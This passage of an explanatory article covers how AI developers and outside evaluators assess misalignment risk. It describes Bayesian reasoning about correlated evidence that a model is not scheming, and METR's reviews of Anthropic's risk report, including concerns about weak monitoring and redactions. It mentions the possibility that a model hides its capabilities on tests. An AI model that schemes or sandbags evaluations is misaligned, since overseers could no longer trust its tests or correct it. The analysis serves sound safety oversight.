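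Combining evidence is safe when the pieces can fail separately. Bowkis and colleagues ask what happens when ten papers all suggest that a model is not scheming, but all rely on the same assumption. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of scheming is 50 percent before reading the papers, and that each paper would always come out favorable for a safe model and half the time for a scheming one. If the papers are independent, ten favorable results are 1,024 times as likely with a safe model as with a scheming one, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case all ten papers would come out favorable either way. The chance of scheming is then about 9 percent, and a thousand more papers that rely on the same assumption would barely lower it.

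Anthropic's supporting claims may overlap in this way. If its methods miss the same kind of misalignment in earlier and current models, its experience with the earlier ones and its tests of the current ones would both be misleading. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which can hardly count as independent.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave an outside opinion in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, on balance, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher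 risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

Limits on capability are easier to test than intentions, because a model either completes a task or fails. But a failure is weaker evidence than a success, since a model might hide what it can do. Anthropic's first claim is therefore that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Developers also have to remake any argument from limited capability for every stronger model.

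The review was itself hard to check. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't examine the models. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, though METR says Anthropic removed nothing and prompted only minor changes.

METR had much more access for two further assessments in November, which examined how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but says the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't repeat the analysis. Much of that evidence had several plausible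 readings, and researchers at both organizations were still unsure how to interpret it.
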